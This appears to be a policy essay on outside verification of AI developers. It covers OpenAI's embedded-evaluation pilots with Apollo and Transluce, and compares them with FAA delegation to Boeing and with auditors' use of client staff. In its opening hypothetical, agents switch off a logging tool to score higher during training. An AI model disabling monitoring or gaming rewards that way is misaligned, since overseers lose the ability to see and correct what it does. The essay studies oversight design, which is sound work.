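Apollo's best option is to look for proof in the records. Suppose it obtains 50,000 attempts from those ten days and finds that agents switched off the tool in 2,000 of them, scoring 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for agents that attempted the same tasks with the tool running. The finding would then rest on data and need no attestation. The engineer's remark would still be valuable, because without it Apollo would have had little reason to look at those ten days.

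If OpenAI then asked Apollo to remove the scores and the description of the scorer from the draft as confidential, Apollo's report would still state that training rewarded agents for switching off a logging tool. It could add that readers can't judge the size of the effect because OpenAI withheld the figures. OpenAI couldn't have the statement deleted merely because it was embarrassing. But almost anything specific about how a lab trains its models is confidential, so a company that wanted to hide a finding could usually give confidentiality as the reason. In the summer OpenAI removed from METR's public report details of how its internal model had been trained, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so to protect confidential information or to avoid embarrassment.

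If the agreed access doesn't cover the records for those ten days, Apollo has to write down what the engineer said and ask OpenAI to attest to it. OpenAI might confirm the statement in full or offer a milder one, such as "a scoring error affected some tasks for a limited period", and Apollo would have to decide whether the milder version was worth having.

OpenAI might also refuse to confirm a statement. Apollo could then report the refusal, but readers can infer less from it if OpenAI often refuses to confirm harmless statements too. In a hypothetical set of 100 employee statements, 20 would damage OpenAI and 80 are harmless. If OpenAI refuses to confirm 12 of the damaging ones and, out of ordinary caution, 8 of the harmless ones, then 60% of its refusals concern damaging statements, and readers should take notice of a refusal. If it is more cautious and refuses to confirm 24 of the harmless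 ones, the share falls to a third. Apollo could help readers interpret refusals by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, if its agreement allows this.

The rule guards against errors by employees, who may misremember things or repeat rumours about teams they don't work on. A verifier that published their casual remarks as findings would deserve little trust. An attestation also commits the company to a statement, so OpenAI can't blame an engineer's confusion if the statement later proves false.

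The rule's weakness is that OpenAI has an incentive to attest quickly to a reassuring statement ("we checked for that and found nothing") and to hesitate over a damaging one. The published employee statements will therefore be more favourable than the ones Apollo heard, even if every published statement is accurate. METR faced a simple version of this problem when it had to take OpenAI's word that nothing critical had happened in the ten or so days before 7 July. A report can limit the problem by marking which facts the verifier established and which the developer only attested to, and by not basing any main conclusion on the attested ones.

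Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If five approved people knew about the faulty scorer, OpenAI can guess who mentioned it. Engineers will realise this before they speak, and they know of a recent example.

### The three dismissed researchers

News broke on 1 October, 19 days after Altman's pledge, that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that they had violated company protocols for handling such information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It said on 9 October that an internal investigation had confirmed the violations.

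The researchers dispute this and say that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes briefing evaluators on a monitor might send them a design document that also describes an unreleased model. Sharing that document may not have been part of the job, even though the briefing was. We can't judge whether this resembles what happened at OpenAI without knowing exactly what the researchers shared and what their managers had told them. A company could also enforce a vague rule selectively, against people whose disclosures it disliked, and this would look much the same to an outsider.

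For staff who want to help a verifier without approval, the episode is discouraging whichever account is right. Good intentions did not protect the three, nor did having a job that, by their account, involved outside evaluators. Volunteers who help in their own time, perhaps with nothing in writing, are in an even weaker position. Under rules like Apollo's, a verifier can't publish what an employee says unless the company attests to it or the records prove it, so an employee who risks their career by speaking without approval would mainly be helping the verifier find the right records.

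Verifiers can reduce that risk through the way they ask for information. Requesting the scorer's records for the whole spring, rather than for 3 to 12 May, avoids prompting the company to ask who mentioned those dates. Interviewing everyone who worked on a system, with the same questions for each, makes it harder to trace an answer to one person. It also gives the company less control over who briefs the verifiers.

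The approved list could help if it states in writing what each person may discuss. The three researchers and OpenAI disagree about what the limits of the job were, and written permission would leave less room for such disagreement. The list doesn't help an employee who isn't on it and knows something that the approved people don't. If that employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI, so the employee gains nothing over going to a manager.

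### Whether the access is enough

The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mowshowitz praises the choice of verifiers and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which largely confirms the complaint for that pilot.

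OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the access is deep and covers the most sensitive tools relevant to the safety claims under review.

A limited start is defensible. The two earlier embedded assessments lasted days or weeks, so neither side has much practice. Evaluators on site come across secrets by accident, and OpenAI can't easily take back access it has given too freely. Transluce treats its six weeks, which include the year-end holidays, as a first step and intends to follow up with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't finalised the details. A limited review can also support a sound but narrow conclusion. For example, six weeks with a selection of OpenAI's tests may be enough to show that those tests miss certain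 kinds of deception.

Apollo's pilot is harder to defend on these grounds because its four claims are broad. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

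The word "initial" in Chen's reply matters because OpenAI had always planned Apollo's work in two stages. But in its November announcement, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, for the first stage, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. If Meinke describes the offer correctly, it covered one part of one model's training, which is hard to reconcile with that list. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess Apollo's claims. The second point is hard to dispute for the third claim, at least, because nobody can learn whether models attempted subversion during internal use by examining part of a model's training.

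The dispute gives some early evidence about an evaluator's right to describe its own working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, and when the scope became a problem, the public heard about it within three weeks of the announcement. Whether speaking out will win Apollo more access is unknown. Chen's irritation shows that it also carries a risk, because OpenAI still decides what Apollo sees and which employees it may question.

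### What *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations on 21 September, between the pledges and the agreements, so the recommendations give an outside view of what OpenAI could have offered. They say evaluators should see what the developer's own employees see when doing similar risk assessments, or what senior alignment researchers see, a benchmark that is easier to check than "employee-like" access. It covers access to staff as well as systems, with options including interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels. If OpenAI's alignment researchers use Slack to discuss whether a test is any good, an evaluator with equal access would read those discussions too.

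They also want developers to grant any further request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator the reason. Transluce's terms leave the decision to OpenAI. Transluce can publish a refusal and can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, but its announcement doesn't mention any duty for OpenAI to give reasons. Such a duty would have required OpenAI to explain each thing it withheld in the dispute with Apollo.

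To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company appoint liaisons to coordinate the review. But this would send many questions through one person, who could unintentionally shape the answers. A verifier should probably therefore use a liaison to arrange interviews, but not accept the liaison's summaries of what others know.

Their advice on editorial control is close to what Apollo and Transluce obtained. The developer sees the report before publication and has a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator controls the text and indicates whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much wider, because it covers a whole class of findings whether or not any of them contains a secret. Apollo's attestation rule differs from a right to redact particular facts because it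 keeps out everything an employee says until the company or the records confirm it.

Charnock and colleagues also propose that a senior employee responsible for safety review the findings, and that the company publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, then to a government body if nothing else works. Evaluators would stay on continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

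If evaluators stayed on site continuously, their familiarity with the developer's staff would become a bigger problem. One remedy is to have colleagues who never work on site review the evidence and the draft. Because they have no friendships with the staff to protect, they are more likely to ask why a report accepts an employee's explanation that nobody checked.

Security rules make it harder for outside reviewers to check the embedded team's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting what evaluators can take off site, but a reviewer who sees only the finished draft can't tell what the embedded team left out. The verifier could negotiate for one or two reviewers to read the underlying records on the developer's premises for a few days at a time, without joining the team's daily work. They would need the same security vetting as the embedded staff. If the developer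 approves them individually, as OpenAI does with Transluce's embedded staff, the verifier should at least publish any refusals.

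## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

OpenAI's employees brief the outside evaluators, who then draw their own conclusions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives company employees a much larger role, letting some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees decide, on the government's behalf, whether their employer's designs meet the safety rules. The FAA has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years, and flying has become very safe in that time. But the system failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX, and Congress then passed a law to shield these employees from interference by their employer.

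### Who appoints, pays and supervises them

The design of every US-built aircraft needs an FAA certificate. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate such findings. In 2005 the agency set up the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company forms a unit of its own employees to do this work for the FAA.

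The federal regulation, eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), limits the unit to the functions listed in an FAA-approved manual. The FAA can inspect the unit at any time and end the authorisation for any reason. A law firm's overview, Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, explains that unit members answer to the FAA when they act for it, even though the company pays them. They can find that parts of a design comply, but the FAA reviews their work before issuing the certificate for a new design.

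The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to certify aircraft on its behalf, and each had a regular contact at the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of these people, then called authorized representatives. They communicated with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the FAA had to answer. One former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the FAA's appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

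The FAA relies on company staff because it has few of its own. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team the FAA commissioned to examine the MAX's certification, counted 24 engineers in the office that oversees Boeing, only six of them senior. That is one engineer for about every 62 Boeing representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

The FAA meant to delegate certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the novel and safety-critical ones for itself. But in 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

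### What the FAA did not learn about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 and killed 157.

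In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 (32%) of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 (87%) of 91. The tasks that moved to Boeing included safety documents on MCAS, which the FAA had at first kept.

The House committee found several cases in which representatives knew something important about the aircraft that the FAA did not. In the most serious, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about this test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it.

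In 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with MCAS in flight, another representative asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, concluded that there was no real violation of a requirement, and made minor adjustments. A representative also asked how bad sensor data would affect MCAS, and colleagues explained the concern away. Neither question reached the FAA, and in both crashes MCAS activated repeatedly in response to bad sensor data. In 2017 a representative also failed to tell the FAA that, on most of the fleet, the alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle sensors did not work.

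An earlier case looks more deliberate. In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An internal email warned that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was only for internal use.

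Apart from this case, the representatives mostly failed by not telling the regulator about problems they had noticed, though they raised some of them with colleagues. They broke no rule by staying silent. They saw their job as checking compliance with particular requirements, and they had no obvious way to report a worrying fact to the regulator if it violated no requirement.

### What the investigations concluded

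The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, that this structure created "inherent conflicts of interest", and that Boeing's representatives could not act independently of the company. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the FAA's review team also found that the FAA had delegated extensively and that Boeing's internal procedures blocked free communication with the agency.

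The Transportation Department's Inspector General had raised similar concerns years earlier. In its list of management challenges for 2012, it warned that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules under the ODA, and that some offices had not dealt with company staff who performed poorly. In 2015 it found that the FAA had no thorough method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee ODA units. Many of the problems the overseers caught were minor, such as paperwork errors. In June 2020 the Inspector General published a report that traced the MAX's certification and documented how the share of the work delegated to Boeing had grown.

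The review team thought that FAA engineers would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had fully understood the system. But the FAA also misses problems in its own reviews. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, federal accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on the MAX's rudder cables. Better information would have made the FAA more likely to catch the MCAS problem, but the agency also needed to be willing to act on it.

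### Survey evidence of pressure

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure", and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also says the 39% reported having "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

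An employer's survey can overstate a problem, because people with a grievance may be more eager to answer, or understate it, because frightened people may keep quiet. The 29% is probably the more important figure, because the FAA depended on these employees to speak up.

The survey also casts doubt on whether simple written rules work. Since 2005 the regulation in the eCFR has required companies to ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect the unit's work. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing also agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA programme would not advocate for the company. Ten months later, more than a third of the representatives who responded to the survey still saw a problem.

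The FAA's staff felt pressure too. Between October 2019 and February 2020 the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, surveyed all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 replied. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% did not think the FAA delegated work appropriately. One compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The 25% response rate and the timing, soon after two crashes, may have skewed the results, but these were the people who were supposed to supervise Boeing's representatives.

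### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation point to its safety record. In a fact sheet published two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA said deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over 20 years. In May 2019, after both crashes, its acting head told foreign regulators that there had been 90 million flights and one passenger death in the past ten years.

This record is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the ODA in particular. Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines are not US airlines, so the figures include none of the 346 deaths, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. The FAA also didn't finish introducing the ODA until about 2009, so much of the improvement came under the older system, in which the agency chose the engineers itself. And safe flying depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as on certification. The record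 does support the more modest claim that aviation can be very safe even when companies pay some of the people who check their designs. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate work to manufacturers' employees.

The other main defence is that the FAA could not hire enough experts to do the work itself. The cost alone doesn't seem prohibitive. If all 1,500 of Boeing's representatives worked full time and each cost $200,000 a year, replacing them would cost $300 million a year. US airlines carried more than 811 million domestic passengers in 2019, so that would be about 37 cents per passenger. In 2020 Congress authorised only $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain certification experts, enough for 135 people at the same assumed cost.

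Hiring more staff wouldn't quickly give the FAA the knowledge that Boeing's engineers have. An engineer who has spent six years on a flight-control system knows things about it that a new recruit would take a long time to learn, and aircraft have become steadily more complex. This is a good reason to involve Boeing's engineers closely, but it doesn't mean they should make the final finding on a system like MCAS.

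### The firewall of 2020

In the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), the U.S. Congress kept delegation but changed who chooses the employees, whom they can talk to and what the company must disclose. The main rules and their apparent gaps are as follows.

| Safeguard | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of individuals | The FAA must approve each new unit member selected since January 2022, and can withdraw approval at any time | The required qualifications cover competence, character and past enforcement action, but not shares in the company |
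| Ban on interference | Supervisors at makers of large aircraft face personal fines if they harass, berate or threaten unit members to influence their work, or burden them with conflicting duties | Milder pressure may not count |
| Reporting of pressure | Unit members must report interference to a company office, which investigates and reports to the FAA | The company writes the account that the FAA reads |
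| Direct contact | Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid unit members and FAA staff to talk; FAA advisers keep in touch with members and monitor their work | A member still has to decide to speak |
| Protection from retaliation | Manufacturers must run a confidential reporting system that staff can use without fear of reprisal; the Act also protects whistleblowers | An employee may struggle to show that a poor pay review was a punishment |
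| Disclosure of dangers | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that act without a pilot's command, and about failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic | The company makes the first judgement of how severe a failure is |
| Limits on delegation | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical features | Routine tasks are exempt |

The FAA can't let a company approve its own unit members, a ban that also appears in the current U.S. Code. The Act also bars FAA supervisors from overseeing a manufacturer that employed them within the past year, and it requires a manufacturer to wait two years before a former FAA inspector who oversaw it can represent it before the agency.

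The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) bans only "blatant or egregious statements or behavior" that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the work improperly. This clearly covers a manager who threatens to fire an engineer, but probably not one who mentions the delivery date and asks whether the engineer is sure. The ban also doesn't address the bias that Moore and colleagues describe, which can occur without pressure from anyone.

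The disclosure rule looks stronger because it doesn't depend on an employee's courage. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA what MCAS did and how it could fail, including any failure it had concluded would be catastrophic. A company that knowingly withholds such information faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The fine is small for Boeing, but a representative can no longer excuse silence by saying that no rule required disclosure.

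### Whether the firewall works

The Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel on safety culture at companies with such delegated authority. According to FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the agency appointed the panel in January 2023, about two years late, and the panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly over pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. This matches the weak point of the law, which is that Boeing still sets the pay of the people the FAA now approves.

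The ban on interference has not ended pressure either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed penalties of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. One case can't establish how common such pressure is, but it suggests that the unit member was willing to make an unwelcome finding, and the FAA found out about the pressure.

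In May 2025 the FAA renewed its delegation to Boeing for three years, saying that it had "observed improvements in most areas" (Aviacionaldia, 2025). The renewal took effect on 1 June 2025. It came while Boeing's safety culture was under scrutiny over a midair incident on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*. The renewal is only modest evidence that the firewall works, because the FAA was judging a programme that it runs and would struggle to replace.

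### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FAA has legal powers that a private AI verifier lacks, such as refusing the certificate Boeing needs to sell an aircraft for use in the United States. AI verifiers mostly work under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. Suppose that, in the hypothetical loan of two engineers, a manager at the developer tells the logs engineer not to mention the 800 unmonitored agent runs. If the verifier found out, it could complain, publish what happened or walk away, but with only a contract it couldn't fine the manager.

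A contract could still copy parts of the firewall, but OpenAI's recent agreements give some of the same controls to OpenAI. The FAA approves Boeing's unit members, but OpenAI itself approves the Transluce employees who come on site. OpenAI also limits which of its employees can speak freely to Apollo, while Boeing can't forbid a unit member to talk to the FAA. A developer that lends staff could agree to let the verifier choose them, to let them tell the verifier anything relevant to the claims under review, and not to punish them for doing so. The last promise would be the hardest to check, as it is at Boeing, because there are many possible reasons for a disappointing bonus.

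Lending AI lab staff to a verifier is in some ways safer than Boeing's arrangement. Boeing's representatives made official findings, while a lent engineer can supply data or advice and leave the findings to the verifier. A verifier with five staff and two borrowed engineers can also closely check most of what those engineers produce, which the FAA could never do for 1,500 representatives. These advantages shrink if the verifier comes to rely more on lent staff. On the MAX, the share of tasks delegated to Boeing rose from about a third to almost nine-tenths in three years, and a busy verifier could gradually drift the same way. It could list at the start the tasks that only its own staff may do, then publish any that it later handed over.

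The silence of Boeing's representatives is probably the most useful warning for AI. The logs engineer could also answer every request accurately without ever mentioning the 800 missing runs. Better instructions would require the engineer to volunteer any fact that could change the verifier's conclusion. The developer should accept the same duty, so that the engineer isn't the only person responsible for reporting bad news.

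The main defence of letting manufacturers' employees certify aircraft is aviation's safety record. AI verifiers can't use this defence because they have no comparable record. Aviation regulators can count accidents over tens of millions of flights, but even with that much evidence, the 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash.

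## Company staff who assist financial auditors

In an arrangement called direct assistance, a client's own staff carry out some of a financial auditor's checks, but the auditor draws the conclusions. These staff have a more limited role than Boeing's unit members, who can make official findings about their employer's aircraft. Direct assistance is the closest established counterpart to donated staff time. The United States permits it, the United Kingdom bans it, and the international standard allows it under stricter conditions than the American standard.

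Many companies employ internal auditors to test their financial controls and look for fraud. An external auditor is an outside firm that gives investors an opinion on the company's accounts. Both do some of the same work, such as tracing payments back to invoices, so an external auditor can save time by having the internal auditors do part of it. The internal auditors then follow the external auditor's instructions while the company still pays them.

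### Three sets of rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of US public companies. AS 2605, in its *Auditing Standards*, covers direct assistance and leaves most of the details to the external auditor. A company's internal auditors can help the external auditor understand the company's controls, test those controls and test the figures in the accounts. The external auditor must assess how competent and objective the internal auditors are, for example by checking whether company policy stops them from reviewing departments where they recently worked.

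The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes standards that many countries adopt or adapt. Its *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) requires the external auditor to ask internal auditors about interests and relationships that could bias them, and to turn away anyone whose objectivity is in serious doubt. It also bars internal auditors from helping the external auditor check work that they took part in and that their department reports to management.

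The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), adopted most of the international standard, but in June 2013 it banned direct assistance for audits of financial periods ending on or after 15 June 2014 (FRC, 2013). *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (FRC, 2013) extends the ban to auditors of overseas subsidiaries if the group's auditor relies on their work. Australia has a similar ban. UK auditors can still use work internal auditors have already done for the company's own purposes, provided they test it and redo part of it.

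| | US (AS 2605) | International (ISA 610) | UK (2013 version of ISA 610) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What internal auditors can do for the auditor | Help to understand and test controls, and test figures | Carry out checks that involve no significant judgement, and only limited judgement where the risk of error is high | Nothing as direct assistance |
| What the auditor must decide | How high the risks are, which errors matter, whether the tests are sufficient, whether major estimates are sound | Much the same, plus whether the company can stay in business and whether its disclosures are adequate | The same as under the international standard |
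| Written undertakings | None | One from the company and one from the internal auditors | None, because the practice is illegal in these audits |
| Rechecking | The auditor supervises, reviews and tests the work as far as the circumstances require | The auditor supervises more closely than usual and traces some of the work back to the original evidence | The auditor redoes some of any existing internal audit work it uses |

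ISA 610 uses unpaid customer bills to illustrate which routine tasks internal auditors can do and which judgements are reserved for the external auditor. An internal auditor can check that the company has correctly sorted the bills by how long overdue they are. But the external auditor has to decide whether the company has set aside enough money for bills that customers will never pay. Anyone can redo the sorting and get the same answer, but deciding how much money is enough requires a forecast, which the company would like to influence.

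Auditors do some tasks themselves, even though the tasks involve little judgement, because company staff could easily tamper with them. For example, auditors often write to a company's customers to confirm how much the customers owe. If the company's staff chose which customers to ask, or opened the replies, they could hide that some customers didn't exist. AS 2605 therefore refers auditors to a rule that they should choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the responses themselves. Under ISA 610, internal auditors also can't take part in discussions of fraud risks or decide on surprise checks, though the external auditor can ask them what they know about fraud.

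### The two letters

Before a company's internal auditors give an external auditor direct assistance under ISA 610, the company must agree in writing to let them follow the external auditor's instructions and not to intervene in that work. The internal auditors must agree in writing to keep confidential any matters the external auditor specifies and to report any threat to their objectivity.

A verifier could copy both letters almost word for word. In the hypothetical loan of two engineers, the developer's letter would forbid managers to tell the logs engineer what to leave out, much as the Boeing firewall does. The engineers' letter could stop them from telling colleagues which attacks the verifier planned to try. But the letters cover only the work, and the company still decides the internal auditor's pay and promotion afterwards.

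ISA 610 also treats a significant financial interest in the company as a possible threat to objectivity, but it exempts pay on the same terms as that of other employees at a similar level. This exemption makes sense for an internal auditor on an ordinary salary. However, an AI engineer's shares might also qualify, however valuable, because everyone on the team received them. A verifier that adopts this standard should ask about shares separately.

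Under ISA 610, the external auditor must tell the company's board, or whoever oversees its management, how much direct assistance it plans to use, and they should agree that this isn't excessive. The auditor must also record who reviewed the work. But the standard doesn't require the auditor to tell investors about the assistance, so they may not know that company employees carried out part of the audit.

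### What rechecking can catch

Rechecking part of the work is the main protection in both the US and international rules, but it can fail if the auditor starts from the wrong records. In the hypothetical case, the logs engineer's export is missing 800 of the 10,000 agent runs. If the verifier picks 50 runs from the export and traces them to the original logs, all 50 will match, because the missing runs can't be in the sample. If it instead picks 50 runs from the billing records, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be missing from the export.

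Financial auditors also distinguish between checking that recorded items exist and checking that the record is complete. For safety claims, completeness will often be harder to check, since a developer rarely has a reason to invent agent runs but may have lost track of some. The verifier should also get the billing records directly from the cloud provider, if there is one, for the same reason that auditors open customers' replies themselves.

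### Effects on cost and quality

Direct assistance ought to make audits cheaper, but the evidence is mixed. Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2011) point out in *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research* that experiments and surveys suggest internal auditors can help lower the external auditor's fee. But studies of company records mostly find no relationship, or find that companies with a larger internal audit contribution pay higher fees.

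*The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees* (Felix, Gramling and Maletta, 2001) compares fees across companies and finds that internal audit's contribution is a significant factor. *Audit Fee Reductions from Internal Audit-Provided Assistance* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2012) examines whether the value of this help depends on how the board oversees internal audit, how well it is resourced and whether the company contracts it out. A well-funded team that answers to the board seems likely to be more useful than a small one that answers to the finance director.

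*Internal audit and audit fees*, a study of the 300 largest public companies by market value, found that those with an internal audit department paid more for their external audit, and that this relationship had strengthened since 2000. The study recorded whether a company had such a department, but not whether the department helped the external auditor. Companies that worry about their controls may buy more of both kinds of audit.

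*The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* gives a closer view of what auditors do because it uses the working papers of a Big Four firm. After allowing for differences in risk, it found that when external auditors relied more heavily on internal audit, they moved some of their work from the end of the year to earlier months but did not change the kind or amount of work they did. If other firms behave the same way, the help mostly relieves the year-end rush, which could still be very useful to a verifier with a deadline.

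An experiment described by the Journal of Accountancy suggests that auditors rely on a client's staff partly because of the budget, even when they have reason to doubt those staff. Audit managers planning work for a hypothetical client cut the planned hours by 16% when the client wanted a lower fee, and by 10% when the client stressed audit quality instead. In both cases, they justified the cuts by relying on internal auditors whose skills were questionable. The experiment didn't test whether the resulting audits would have missed anything.

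These studies deal more with internal audit's general contribution than with direct assistance. They measure fees, hours and timing, but not how many errors the auditors missed or whether investors trust the resulting accounts less. So they offer little help in choosing between the American and British rules, and the arguments for each are based mainly on principle.

### Whether to permit it or ban it

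The case for banning direct assistance is that every part of an audit should be independent. Accountancy Age's *Internal auditors banned from engagement teams* (2013) quotes the objection that direct assistance leaves part of the audit to "individuals that are not independent". Nick Land, a board member of the FRC, said the ban supported stakeholders' expectation that external auditors should be free from threats to their independence. Even ISA 610 states that excessive use of direct assistance may affect how people perceive the audit's independence.

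The international standard, ISA 610, also conflicted with the accountants' code of ethics, which expects everyone on the audit team to be independent. According to the IAASB, the board that writes the code proposed a new definition of "engagement team" to resolve this. The definition now excludes internal auditors who give direct assistance under ISA 610. This makes the two documents consistent but doesn't make the internal auditors any more independent. An AI verifier could similarly declare its whole team independent by not counting the lent engineers as members, so readers should ask who did the work as well as who was on the team.

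Supporters of direct assistance can reply that internal auditors are not ordinary employees. The IIA, their professional body, describes "complete independence from management" as the defining characteristic of internal audit, because the department should report directly to the organisation's governing body. The IIA has an interest in the matter, and "complete" is too strong for people on the company's payroll. AS 2605 and ISA 610 both state that internal auditors lack the independence required of an external auditor. Still, reporting to the board gives them some protection from the managers whose work they check.

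Under the British rule, an auditor can rely on a test that internal auditors carried out unsupervised in March, but can't have them carry out the same test under its supervision in April. This is slightly odd, because one would expect the supervised test to be more reliable. The FRC argues that a ban creates a clearer division of responsibility. An auditor using the March test treats it as the company's evidence and examines it accordingly, but might treat the April test as its own work and check it less.

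South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, decided in February 2014 to ban direct assistance from internal auditors. As its *The use of direct assistance by internal audit to an external auditor* (2014) recounts, it then consulted more widely on how common the practice was and reconsidered in May. It went on to permit direct assistance, while reminding auditors that the partner in charge remains fully responsible. The UK may instead be tightening its rules. The Chartered IIA, the British body for internal auditors, describes a proposal to apply the same ban to outside checks of companies' sustainability reports.

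For AI, the choice between banning help from the developer's staff and allowing it for limited tasks probably depends on how well the verifier can supervise them. A ban is easy to enforce because nobody has to argue about how much judgement a task involves. But a developer's systems are less standardised than financial accounts, so a verifier would lose more by refusing inside help than a financial auditor does. Allowing limited help seems reasonable if the verifier has enough staff of its own to recheck the work, but risky if it is borrowing engineers because it lacks that staff.

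### KPMG staff who worked for its clients

Staff can also move from the auditor to the client. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies and oversees the PCAOB, is much stricter about this. In January 2014 KPMG, one of the Big Four, agreed to pay $8.2 million to settle charges that it had broken independence rules with three audit clients (SEC, 2014).

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2014) describes a senior tax lawyer who retired early from an affiliate of a KPMG client in August 2007. KPMG hired the lawyer in November and lent them back to the affiliate, where they did essentially the same job under the same supervisor. The lawyer had no other duties at KPMG, argued the affiliate's case before customs officials and was allowed to hold shares in the client. By December 2008, KPMG had supplied 1,897 hours of work under this arrangement.

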